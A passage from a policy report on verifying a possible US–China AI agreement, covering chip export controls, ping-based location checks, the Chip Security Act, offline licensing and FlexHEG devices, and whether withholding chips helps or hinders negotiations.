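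Other schemes involve a milder form of denial. Scher and Thiergart note that export controls make monitoring easier by concentrating chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments have to take part. They add that an international agreement might be unnecessary, at least for a while, if export controls and strong cybersecurity preserved the American lead. Shavit's proposal to track the chip supply could also lead to denial if chipmakers refused to sell to anyone outside the system. In each case the parties have a reason for restricting sales, since unmonitored chips abroad could undo the agreement, but buyers outside it have no say in the restriction.

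American export controls would also make it harder to compile a complete chip inventory, which is central to the imagined agreement. An honest Chinese declaration would include smuggled chips, and their serial numbers could show American investigators which dealers had sold them. Owners would therefore want to leave such chips off the list, even if they used them only for permitted work. To solve this, the parties could offer an amnesty for chips declared by a certain date, or let inspectors count chips without recording serial numbers, though the second option would make the inventory less reliable.

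### What Chinese and American scholars accept

Most of these schemes come from Western researchers, but a treaty would need the Chinese government to want it. A partial exception is *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese, American and European scholars that the Safe AI Forum published in November 2026. It argues that verification could help the two countries keep shared safety commitments with more confidence in each other, and could widen their cooperation on risks that cross borders. It also discusses how to turn the general goals of AI governance into concrete claims that someone can check.

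Lu Chuanying, Wang Dong and their co-authors describe three complementary approaches to verification, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. These seem to correspond roughly to checks by people and institutions, cryptographic evidence, and monitoring of the hardware. Lu, Wang and the other Chinese co-authors thus accept that a state's promises about AI should be open to checking, and that the checks may extend beyond paperwork. They support joint work on verification methods that both sides could trust, and call for further research, testing and talks with public authorities and industry to find arrangements both countries would accept. They link more ambitious measures to more capable future AI systems.

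Dong Ting, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has taken a similar position on the technical side. Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* calls for tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did, and points out that cryptography can prove such facts to outsiders without revealing the model's weights or data. This is close to the filterability that Western proposals seek. It still falls far short of admitting American inspectors to a Chinese data centre, and none of these scholars can commit their government to that. Chinese researchers may find proofs more acceptable than visits partly because proofs reveal less about where the chips are.

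### The four questions applied to the schemes

All the schemes would verify compliance with an accepted limit, at least for the states that join. They differ more in who would see the information and what would happen after a refusal.

| Scheme | What is it for? | Which legal act binds the monitored party? | Who collects the information, and who sees it? | What follows a refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
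| Shavit's chip logs | Ruling out secret large training runs | A treaty, or domestic law for a company | Inspectors read hashes; trusted computers handle the records | An unexplained hash counts as evidence of a violation |
| Scher and Thiergart's inspections | Locating chips and ruling out large training runs | An international agreement | Inspectors from other states; the host can often withhold its code | Left to the agreement |
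| Baker and colleagues' six layers | Confirming rules on models, data and code | An agreement, except for the intelligence layer | Devices and inspectors under agreed rules; intelligence agencies keep their own findings | A presumed violation, or a procedural one |
| The Oxford survey's verified data centre | Confirming rules on computation | An international agreement | A jointly inspected facility, which releases only results | Left to the agreement |
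| MIRI draft, for members | Preventing superintelligence | The agreement they joined | Coalition inspectors, with separate American and Chinese checks | Sanctions and, if necessary, disruption |
| MIRI draft, for non-members | Preventing superintelligence | No agreement; suppliers' export laws | Exporters and intelligence agencies, for the coalition | Loss of supply, sanctions or disruption |

Shih and colleagues aim to give each country confidence in the other's safety commitments. The governments would have to set any legal duty and any rule on who sees the results, and the paper treats their consent as not yet secured.

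*How to Catch a GPU* does not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, or what response would be enough to deter violations. Both questions matter for all of these schemes. A sensor in a Chinese data centre might stop working for a week because of a faulty power supply or because someone disabled it deliberately. Under the imagined agreement, 100,000 chips could perform about a quarter of a threshold run in that time. The parties would need a rule for how much unexplained downtime counts as a violation, and a body with the power to decide whether an explanation is good enough. New START's commission lacked that power.

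## Location checks and other controls built into AI chips

Engineers can also build functions into a chip or server that report on or limit its use. Researchers call these hardware-enabled mechanisms. The simplest kind estimates where a chip is. Nvidia already offers software that does this, and by early December 2026 the US Congress was close to requiring location checks on exported AI chips. Some researchers hope that the same mechanisms could later verify an AI agreement between rivals.

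### How a signal's delay limits the distance

The best-known technique, ping-based location verification, uses landmark servers, which are computers at known locations. A landmark server sends the chip a random number over the internet and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back. The server confirms the signature, which only that chip should be able to produce, and stops the clock. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the answer in advance.

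Light in an optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. The signal has to go out and come back, so:

maximum distance = round-trip time ÷ 2 × 200 km per millisecond

If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds:

10 ÷ 2 × 200 = 1,000 km

The true distance is usually much shorter, because cables follow indirect routes and every router adds delay. The owner can add more delay, which makes the chip seem farther away, but cannot make the signal travel faster. A careful checker would allow for radio and laser links, whose signals travel at nearly 300 kilometres per millisecond, and assume that a chip replying within 10 milliseconds could be up to 1,500 kilometres away. That is still precise enough for many purposes. China's Hainan island is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip that answers a Singapore server within 10 milliseconds is not on Hainan or the Chinese mainland.

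It is harder to tell which country a chip is in when it is near a border. Hanoi is about 140 kilometres from China, so a server in Hanoi would need a reply within 1.4 milliseconds to rule out a Chinese location, and ordinary network equipment can use up much of that time. Adding landmark servers helps, and fewer than 500 could locate chips with good accuracy worldwide, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. The article also quotes James Petrie, a former firmware engineer at Intel, as saying that the update to the chips would not take much work. IAPS found that a software-only version would be feasible and fairly cheap. It would be less precise than GPS but harder to fool.

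A reply that passes the location check shows only that the device holding the chip's key is inside the circle. A smuggler who extracted the key could put it in a small device in Singapore, which would keep replying while the chip ran in Shenzhen. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by physical quirks of its hardware instead of a stored key. Their method re-identified up to 100 percent of chips in small tests, but it would have to work across millions.

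The reply also does not show who is using the chip or for what. A Malaysian data centre that rents all its chips to a Chinese company would pass every check. A smuggled chip with no internet connection would send no reply, and investigators would have to distinguish it from chips that are broken, switched off or on a network the owner has isolated for security.

### What CSET's simulations found

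The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University published a detailed comparison of location checks in 2026. Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen covered five categories of method, including geolocation, which has three techniques. They judged each method by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise described the results in an interview with Emily Tavenner, *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026).

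| Method | How it works | Meets all four criteria? |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Inspectors visit and check the chips | Yes |
| Mail-in inspection | The owner sends chips away for checking | No |
| Video inspection | The owner shows the chips on camera | No |
| Inventory management tools | Software lists the chips an operator runs | No |
| Geolocation by GPS | Satellites fix the position | No |
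| Geolocation by network topology | The networks a chip connects to suggest where it is | No |
| Geolocation by ping | Reply times limit the distance | Yes |

All the rejected methods fell short on security, and some also on accuracy or verifiability. The researchers recommend that BIS, the US export control agency, initially let companies use any method that meets the four criteria.

They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating what inspections and pings would cost in each and how many diverted chips they would detect. Pings detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections in every scenario, probably because every visit costs money, while a landmark server can check another thousand chips for almost nothing.

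The result is good evidence about cost, but it does not show that pings would find more chips in total. A cheap method can have the best ratio and still miss the most capable smugglers, who could afford to extract keys. Feldgoise said pings have serious limitations and recommended supplementing them with physical inspections, especially to follow up suspicious results. He also said nobody can know how much smuggling location checks would deter.

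### What the Chip Security Act would require

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, sponsored it in the House. Lawmakers have rewritten it several times, and the final text was not public in early December 2026. A July 2025 draft, the US House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), would give the Commerce Department, which includes BIS, one year to require a location-verification mechanism for every advanced AI chip before it is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country.

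The draft lets companies choose among methods. They could carry out regular audits at the buyer's site, or an American company that keeps secure control of the chips could certify that it still has them all. They could also use pings or another method Commerce considers reliable. The draft does not require a "kill switch" that lets someone disable a chip remotely, or a function that stops the chip working outside a set area.

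Companies would collect most of the data. A licence holder would have to report promptly to BIS if it had credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had the wrong user or had been tampered with. Another clause would let Commerce verify the location and ownership of any exported chip, record where each one is and who uses it, and require licence holders to supply the information. A future administration could use that clause to build a complete register without asking Congress again. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that campaigns for the bill, says there would be no real-time feed to the government and that data would stay with companies unless there was a problem to report. That is a fair account of the reporting duty, but it omits the clause on Commerce's powers.

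An earlier version of the bill would also have required Commerce to study "workload verification methods" and ways to change how illegally acquired chips function. The July draft seems to have dropped both, leaving the bill more narrowly focused on location.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that the committee's version would require the equivalent of 10 more full-time staff at BIS and $12 million by 2031 (*H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act*, 2026). Companies that make or sell the chips without needing a licence would have to give Commerce information on request. A later text, the US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), begins with an assessment of possible mechanisms, which may have been a concession to companies that doubted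 the technology.

Supporters then attached the bill to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reported in July that the Senate version would include it. By November that version included it and two other bills on chips and chipmaking equipment, and the Trump administration had discussed the measures with lawmakers without endorsing them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that on 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the sponsors needed to include the bill in the final package. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, and the president had to sign it.

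### Arguments over the Act

Supporters argue that BIS can't visit enough sites, and that it could use a cheap automatic check to choose which ones to visit. The July draft also suggests that better tracking could allow larger and faster shipments to friendly countries, because officials would worry less about where the chips went. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, concedes that software checks are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware. But it argues that a smuggler supplying a large data centre would have to fool the checks on thousands of chips, and that better hardware would probably take a lot more research.

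The industry mainly objects that the technology is unproven. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports Foster's claim that Nvidia's representatives told him in private that of course the company could meet them, but never put it in writing. Nvidia did not confirm his account. Nvidia's own software can already indicate which country a chip is in, so the objection is now stronger against claims that location checks are highly secure than against the basic idea of checking location.

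Tech Policy Press' *Why tracking the location of AI chips is a mirage* argues that a chip's location means little without context. A chip in Singapore might serve an American company's regional customers or belong to a cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. The article is correct, and no location check will distinguish between these cases. Since November 2026, the US rule on renting computing abroad has covered part of this gap, but it depends on customer records.

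The most important objection for an agreement is that foreign customers may distrust a chip that reports its location to Americans, suspect it can do more than that, and buy elsewhere. Nvidia sees worries about tracking and hidden access as the same commercial problem, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Supporters reply that a ping needs no access to the customer's work, since the chip only signs a random number. The CAIS Action Fund contrasts the ping with the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device with a built-in way for American law enforcement to read messages.

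The reply is right about the ping itself, but a customer also has to trust the chip's built-in software, or firmware, which answers the ping, and whoever can sign updates to it. Nvidia can sign updates for its chips with or without the Act, but a new legal duty to report to the US government gives foreign customers another reason to consider how Nvidia might use that power.

### The summons over the H20

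The Chinese government raised this concern less than three months after Cotton introduced the bill. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain the security risks of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for Chinese customers under the US rules, and to supply documents. Washington had blocked the chip's sale in April and agreed in July to let it resume. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions, and said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips had location tracking and that the company could shut them down remotely. The security expert Bruce Schneier quotes a news report of the statement in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025).

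Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors for remote access or control. A few days later it published a post in which its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that back doors and kill switches would help hackers and hostile governments and damage trust in American technology. The Chinese regulator's statement included no technical evidence, and an expert's view that a company could build such a function does not show that it has. Beijing also had a commercial motive, because it was promoting domestic chips. Still, the regulator was right about what some members of Congress wanted. Foster had told Reuters that he would propose rules to track chips and to stop unlicensed ones from starting up.

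In December 2025 Nvidia announced its own location software, now called Fleet Intelligence, which customers could choose to install. It uses the confidential-computing functions in Nvidia's recent chips and estimates location from the delay in messages to Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. Nvidia presented it mainly as a way for data centres to monitor the health and inventory of their own chips.

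Nvidia changed the terms a year later, though the software itself may have changed very little. On 30 November 2026 it said that some specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to run the management tool, which had been optional, as a condition of supply, so that the Commerce Department could audit which chips they had and where. Nvidia would also check sites after delivery. The tool then covered more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. That is less than a quarter of the 450,000 that one estimate says smugglers took into China in 2024 and 2025.

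### Offline licensing

A location check can only reveal that a chip is in the wrong country, whereas offline licensing could stop the chip from working. A regulator gives each chip a digital licence that allows it to run for a set time or perform a set number of operations. The regulator signs the licence with a secret key, and the chip's firmware checks the signature. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops until the owner installs a new licence. The chip needs no internet connection, because the owner can carry the licence to it as a file.

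In 2024, Petrie published a version of this that could be added through a firmware update. It depends on three security features, which stop a chip from running altered firmware, prevent the owner from reinstalling an older version, and protect a small memory that keeps its contents when the power is off. Based on public documents, he found that the H100 seems to have all three. He acknowledged that someone with the right equipment could physically attack the chip, although attacking thousands of chips reliably might be difficult and expensive.

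Monthly licences that let 100,000 H100s work at a normal pace would allow the site about 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold in the imagined US–Chinese agreement. A simple licence counts operations without distinguishing training from answering users' requests, so the regulator could prevent a large training run only by keeping the whole site's total low, which would also reduce service to customers.

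Export controls let a government block chip sales to a buyer it distrusts. With offline licensing, it could allow the sale and later refuse to renew the chips' licences, which would do much more damage to a company that had come to depend on the chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests licensing for future cases where AI risks warrant it or the buyer is less trusted. Infobae reported that Foster said in November 2026 he would introduce a bill the following year to require licences for operating advanced chips.

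Licensing would make the fears behind the H20 summons realistic. If Washington held the key, it could stop another country's data centres by letting their licences expire. An attacker who stole the key could issue licences to anyone, and a failure at the licensing office could shut down a hospital's AI services along with a rival's research laboratory. These risks grow with the share of the world's chips that depend on one key.

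### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple have proposed a more ambitious device called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, which they designed with international agreements in mind. A small separate "guarantee processor" sits next to the AI chip and monitors its use, and a secure enclosure protects both against physical tampering.

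The guarantee processor could monitor the AI chip's work, so it could apply more detailed rules than a meter can. If an agreement banned training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the guarantee processors in a cluster could detect that their chips were training one model, add up their operations and stop the run before it reached the limit. They could also let the owner prove to another country that the run had stayed below the limit, without revealing the model or the data. The same chips could still process customers' requests.

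The devices are called "flexible" because parties could load new rules as AI changed, instead of replacing the hardware whenever better algorithms made an old threshold useless. The designers describe verification-based agreements, in which states use the devices to show one another that they are complying, and ruleset-based agreements, in which the chips automatically enforce rules that arrive as signed updates.

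FlexHEG's designers want the whole system to be open source, so that Chinese and American engineers could examine the same design. This would ease suspicion more than any assurance from a manufacturer. Someone would still have to check that the finished devices match the design, and protect them from a government that owns them for years and can take hundreds apart to find a weakness. The designers acknowledge that the work is technically challenging. FlexHEG may also do more than some agreements need. A device that can see a developer's model and stop the chip would be a valuable target for spies, even if its makers were honest.

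### Can one device serve both regimes?

There are solid technical grounds to hope that chip controls could also help verify an agreement, because the timing measurement is the same whoever uses it. According to the Oxford survey *Verification for International AI Governance*, investing in verification now can reduce the costs and security concerns of a future agreement. Tamper-resistant enclosures, for instance, would be useful both for chip controls and for verifying an agreement.

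But international use is different from cooperative verification. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* points out that location checks could help countries work together to keep advanced chips from terrorists and rogue states. In that example, suppliers cooperate to deny chips to others, much as the Nuclear Suppliers Group does with centrifuge parts, and the people they are watching have not agreed to anything.

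An export official and a treaty inspector would also interpret the same location reading differently. The official would care if a single chip had moved from an approved company to an unapproved one. An inspector checking the imagined threshold could ignore that, but would worry if about 8,000 chips stopped responding for a year, because that is enough computing for a secret training run. Neither would learn anything about chips that were never registered, so location checks do little to find undeclared compute.

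Before the parties could use Nvidia's software, or whatever the Chip Security Act produces, to verify a treaty, they would have to extend it to both sides' chips. The Act would apply to chips exported under US law, but not to the same chips in American data centres or to processors that Huawei makes in China. China would have little reason to sign an agreement that tracked only its imports, so American companies would have to let a foreign government or an international body confirm where their own chips are. Getting that through Congress could be as hard as any other part of the treaty. Older chips would also need an update. Nvidia has been exploring support for earlier models, but the owner of a smuggled chip has good reason not to install the update.

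Engineers from both countries would have to inspect the design and take random samples apart to check that they match it. US export controls cover technology as well as goods, so showing Chinese engineers the inside of Nvidia's latest chip could itself require a licence. The parties could avoid this problem by putting the location function in a separate, simple device with a published design and attaching it to both countries' servers. The device would need a tamper-proof connection to the chip, because otherwise the owner could move the chip and leave the device behind.

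The parties would also have to share control of the firmware signing keys. Nvidia signs the firmware for its own chips, while a treaty device could require signatures from both governments before its firmware changes. This would stop either side from adding a hidden function, but it would also let each block security repairs. If a neutral third party also held a key and any two signatures were enough, repairs could go ahead without one government's consent, though so could other changes to the devices in its data centres. Neither great power seems likely to accept that for a device that can stop chips, but they might tolerate it for one that only answers pings.

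A device built for a treaty could collect less data than one built for export control. Commerce wants to know who uses each chip, whereas inspectors checking declared sites would need only a yes or no answer on whether each registered chip is still near its site. Each country could host landmark servers for the other. If a server stood a few kilometres from a data centre, a reply within half a millisecond would show that the chip was within 50 kilometres of the server. A server across the border could not locate the chip nearly as precisely. Both sides would have to seal these servers against tampering, and the inspectors would still learn where the sites were.

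A right to withdraw is the hardest condition to build into hardware. Arms control treaties usually let a party leave after about three months' notice. Withdrawing from a location check is simple, because the party can stop answering pings and its chips will keep working. With offline licences or a FlexHEG ruleset, the designers have to decide what the chips do when no valid licence or rule arrives. If the chips stop, a state that withdraws loses its computing power, so its right to leave means little. If they keep working without limits, a state could build a large cluster under the agreement, give notice, and start a forbidden training run three months later. Negotiators might instead have the limits loosen over a year or so, giving the other parties time to respond.

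### The four questions before and after

| | Location check under US export law | Location check under a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| What is it for? | Catching diversion, to keep chips from restricted users | Confirming that declared chips stay at declared sites |
| Which legal act binds the monitored party? | US export law, licence terms and the seller's conditions | An agreement that covers both sides' chips |
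| Who collects the information, and who sees it? | Companies collect it and report problems; Commerce can demand the rest | Both parties or an international body, through servers that both have inspected |
| What follows a refusal? | Loss of supply | Suspicion or a finding of violation, then dispute |

Some arrangements would fall between denial and cooperative verification. The July 2025 draft asks Commerce to recommend looser export controls for some countries if their chips carry approved security mechanisms. Malaysia, for example, might sign an agreement with Washington that required location software in all its data centres, and get faster licences in return. Malaysia would have consented to a binding agreement, but the United States would still have set the limit. Malaysia would have no right to check the location of chips in American data centres, and it would lose its supply if it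 refused the agreement. Iran's procurement channel gave the buyer more say, because Iran sat on the body that reviewed each sale.

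## Whether withholding chips helps or hinders an AI agreement

On 16 November 2026 the US government issued its rule against renting advanced chips to Chinese companies abroad. Three days later Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, and Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety. Analysts disagree about how chip controls and coordination affect each other. Some hope the controls will keep the United States so far ahead that it won't need an agreement. Some see them as leverage for getting one, and others think they have made China less willing to negotiate. Sceptics doubt that chips matter enough to have any of these effects. The two governments have never negotiated a limit on AI, so no past case settles the question, but observers can check the claims each view depends on.

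### A lead in place of an agreement

Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that strong export controls and cybersecurity could preserve the American lead and make an agreement unnecessary for a while. The US government could then control the most advanced AI through domestic regulation, without fearing that a foreign developer would overtake American ones.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* measures the American lead over China in months. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average, based on public release dates. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that the top American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which should put them about 13 months ahead. Chinese developers recover about 6.5 of those months through distillation, which means training a model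 on the outputs of a stronger one. The ChinaTalk article suggests that they gain a little more from other advantages of following, such as buying training data cheaply once it is a few months old.

These figures give a rough price for slowing down. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so each doubling is worth a quarter of 13 months, or 3.25. If American developers gave up half their compute and distillation still recovered 6.5 months:

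remaining lead = 13 − 3.25 − 6.5 ≈ 3 months

Giving up half of what was left would erase the lead. But developers who slow down also release less for others to copy. If distillation closes half of whatever lead exists, about five months would remain after the first cut and three after the second. The ChinaTalk article concludes that pacing, the deliberate slowing of frontier AI development, would shrink the American lead without necessarily eliminating it, so the United States could regulate without waiting for China.

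A lead of this size delays dangerous models but does not stop anyone from building one. If American developers halted at a capability they considered too risky, Chinese developers could reach it about seven months later, or 13 to 14 months later if they had nothing to copy. By then the United States would need safety methods good enough to continue, or an agreement after all. The lead may satisfy people who worry mainly that China will get there first, but those who worry that any developer could lose control of a powerful system gain only roughly a year.

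Some writers want the United States to keep its lead and make no agreement at any stage. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, argue that China favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat. They say American courts would enforce a treaty at home, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies ignored it. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* recommends talking to Beijing but avoiding binding commitments and verifiable metrics. The risk of Chinese cheating is a good reason to reject an unverified pledge, but a weaker reason to reject a treaty with inspectors. The claim that China is eager for arms control is also hard to reconcile with the account of Seth Center, who led the American delegation to the only dedicated AI talks between the two countries before 2026. He told WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI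 could inform this week's summit* (2026) that he found the Chinese side courteous but uninterested in AI risk.

### The threat to throttle trade

Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, take it for granted that the United States needs a deal. China, they argue, will not sign a pacing agreement that keeps it permanently in second place, so Washington must be prepared to threaten to throttle trade in order to get one that binds both countries. The underlying bargain is simple. China signs if:

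its prospects under the deal > its prospects without one

Restricting China's chip supply worsens its prospects without an agreement, which makes refusing one less attractive. The United States could also improve the agreement for China by offering chips or a guarantee of parity. A deal that froze China's disadvantage would need a much harsher threat to win its acceptance than one that did not.

China wants technology that Washington controls. Beijing sought looser export controls before the September summit and had separately asked for relief on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, according to Tech Trenches' *Why the US Wants an AI Deal With China*. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party finds that China's weakness in chipmaking equipment leaves it with weaker chips, lagging models and a dependence on foreign cloud computing. The committee complains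 that Washington has not fully used this dependence. China remains the largest market for chipmaking equipment despite the restrictions.

But China can restrict trade too. It refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, metals used in the strong magnets in motors, hard drives and factory machines. In April 2025 it answered Trump's tariffs by requiring export licences for seven of them, and some carmakers soon ran short of magnets. In October it announced that foreign companies would need Chinese permission to export certain goods containing as little as 0.1 percent Chinese rare earths by value, a rule much like the American one on foreign goods with American content. The United States had just extended its own controls to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. At the end of the month each side suspended its new rule, in what TBPN Digest's *Former NSC official Chris McGuire on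 the US-China tech freeze* (2025) calls a freeze-for-freeze agreement. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* describes the Chinese retaliation of 2025 as effective and says that Trump backed down. The research firm Rhodium Group likewise reads his decision to allow sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China again as a tacit admission that Chinese pressure worked.

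Washington has so far sold chip access for money. In August 2025 it let Nvidia and AMD resume some sales to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue, after Trump first asked for 20, according to *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026). In December it opened the way for sales of the more powerful H200 in return for 25 percent. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that Trump had already won a trade truce from Xi in October without offering any chips, and seems to have received nothing from China for the H200. None of these sales involved a limit on AI, so they don't show whether China would accept one in exchange for chips, but they give Beijing a reason to think that a future embargo would be temporary.

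The person negotiating also has to control the threat. GZERO Media attributes the November rule largely to public anger over Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang and his affair with a suspected Chinese agent. A president who tightens controls to calm a scandal can't easily trade them away a month later. Congress may also take the decision from him. According to Esposito and Sergi's *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* (2026), the AI Overwatch Act, which a House committee advanced in January 2026, would give both chambers 30 days to review and potentially block a licence for advanced chips, and would oblige the government to refuse licences for any chip more powerful than the H200. Such a law would make the threat more believable, but relief would then need an act of Congress. Relief is worth little if the next president can withdraw it, as happened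 to Iran in 2018.

### How quickly the leverage is fading

The leverage also shrinks as China makes its own chips. Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of China's advanced AI chip market had fallen from about 95 percent to effectively zero, according to Tech Trenches. Beijing has steered companies from the H200 to Huawei and Cambricon chips, and some local governments subsidised data centres that switched. FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025) reported that China would also exclude some approved American chips from its subsidy programmes.

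Huang's figure does not show that Chinese chips now do the work. It covers Nvidia's lawful sales, while Chinese companies have also used smuggled chips and rented ones in Malaysia and elsewhere. It came from an executive who was campaigning for permission to sell. A domestic share of the market would be a better measure, but it too would mislead if it counted a slow chip and a fast one equally. At CFR, the Council on Foreign Relations, a speaker told journalists that the H200 was six times better than the best chip available to China, which did not plan to match it for two years. On that ratio:

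Chinese chips needed to replace 100,000 H200s = 100,000 × 6 = 600,000

China would have less trouble powering the chips than making them, since it generates more electricity than the United States but its factories would have to use restricted equipment. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, estimated that the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million. The gap in computing power is wider than this threefold gap in numbers because the American chips are faster. CSIS considers the totals less important than whether China can concentrate enough of its compute.

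China has made more progress in running finished models on its own chips than in training new ones on them. DeepSeek adapted the model it released in April 2026 to Huawei's Ascend chips but reportedly still trained it on Nvidia's, according to Safehouse Briefing's *China Is Learning How to Be Behind*. If that pattern holds, American leverage will last longest over large training runs, which are also what most proposed agreements would limit. A threat to cut off chips would matter much less to a Chinese hospital or search engine that already runs its AI on Ascend. So the bargain that Goldstein and Salib want is probably still possible, but it will get harder to reach each year.

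### How controls breed distrust

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in 2024 to discuss AI risk, at the two presidents' request. According to *MAD problem*, a magazine article that draws on people familiar with the talks, the United States sent security officials and technical experts. China sent political officials, who refused to discuss AI safety until Washington lifted its chip controls. On this evidence, withholding chips prevented the discussion of AI risk that the United States wanted.

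Some in China suspect that American companies use safety as a pretext for controlling the technology, and that requests to share safety data are a ruse to obtain Chinese secrets. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment, an expert on nuclear negotiations, says in the same article that Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior country. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the chip controls partly to "compute governance", the idea that governments can regulate AI through its hardware. Western verification proposals rest on the same idea, so a Chinese reader could reasonably see an offer to count chips as the next stage of the chip controls.

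The effect on hardware is easier to see. Beijing summoned Nvidia over the H20 after American lawmakers proposed tracking chips. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* notes that in September 2025 the same regulator again told companies not to buy Nvidia's products. Esposito and Sergi report that concerns about Nvidia's tracking capabilities have also caused friction over the H200. A treaty that relied on functions inside American chips would therefore start with a suspicious host country and a shrinking number of chips to monitor.

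China's drive for its own AI supply chain long predates the American restrictions, according to the Carnegie Endowment, and GZERO Media observes that China kept investing in its own chips while it depended on American ones. This history weakens the claim that the controls caused the drive. Relaxing the controls might still slow the investment. The Hindustan Times column *The Jensen Huang Panic* argues that letting Chinese developers rent American chips abroad took business away from Chinese chipmakers. If so, the November rule will send some of that business back.

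Chip controls may also have been a convenient reason to refuse. American diplomats complain that Beijing often suspends talks on one subject to protest about another, as it did with climate talks in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. Center concluded that the Chinese side in Geneva had simply sought geopolitical advantage. Both his account and the one in *MAD problem* could explain China's behaviour, because a government can sincerely resent the controls and also use them as an excuse.

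Events in November 2026 provide a small test. China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the new rule, and on 17 November Beijing threatened countermeasures. Two days later, in its account of the Shenzhen meeting, China called for cooperation on AI risk and did not mention chip controls, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The controls had stopped discussion in 2024, but the tighter version did not do so in 2026. Center had noticed changes in China's position by September, before the new rule. He said that more Chinese researchers took the risks seriously than in 2024, and that China's own capable models had given its leaders confidence. Either change may help explain the difference. However, talks commit neither side to anything, and admitting inspectors would require far more trust.

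Two Chinese scholars quoted after the meeting wanted the dispute contained, but neither made lifting the controls a condition for talks on AI. He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization told Global Times (2026), a state newspaper, that the United States must take concrete steps to address the frictions it had introduced. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University told The Straits Times that strategic competition would not easily change and that domestic politics must not hold relations hostage.

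Private conversations give a mixed picture. An author who toured Chinese AI institutes and companies told The Wire China that people there raised AI safety without prompting, although friends who had worked on the chip controls had led him to expect the opposite. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, a columnist recalls telling a counterpart in Beijing that Washington and Moscow took more than ten years after the Cuban crisis of 1962 to start coordinating on nuclear weapons. The counterpart replied that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union". If many Chinese officials share that reading of the Cold War, lifting the chip controls would not be enough to make them want a treaty. Robert Wright argues in Nonzero's *The coming US-China rapprochement* that narrow deals inside a hostile relationship will not keep anyone secure as AI advances.

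### Why chips may be a weak card

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) gives three reasons why chips are not a permanent chokepoint. Smuggling is profitable and enforcement has gaps. Developers can improve models through better algorithms and design without more computing power, as DeepSeek did. Countries now also compete over how quickly their companies and public services adopt AI, and smaller models are often enough for that.

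The smuggling argument is true but limited. One estimate puts the number of chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025 at 450,000. Compared with the CSIS estimate of all Chinese accelerators:

450,000 ÷ 4,600,000 ≈ 10 percent

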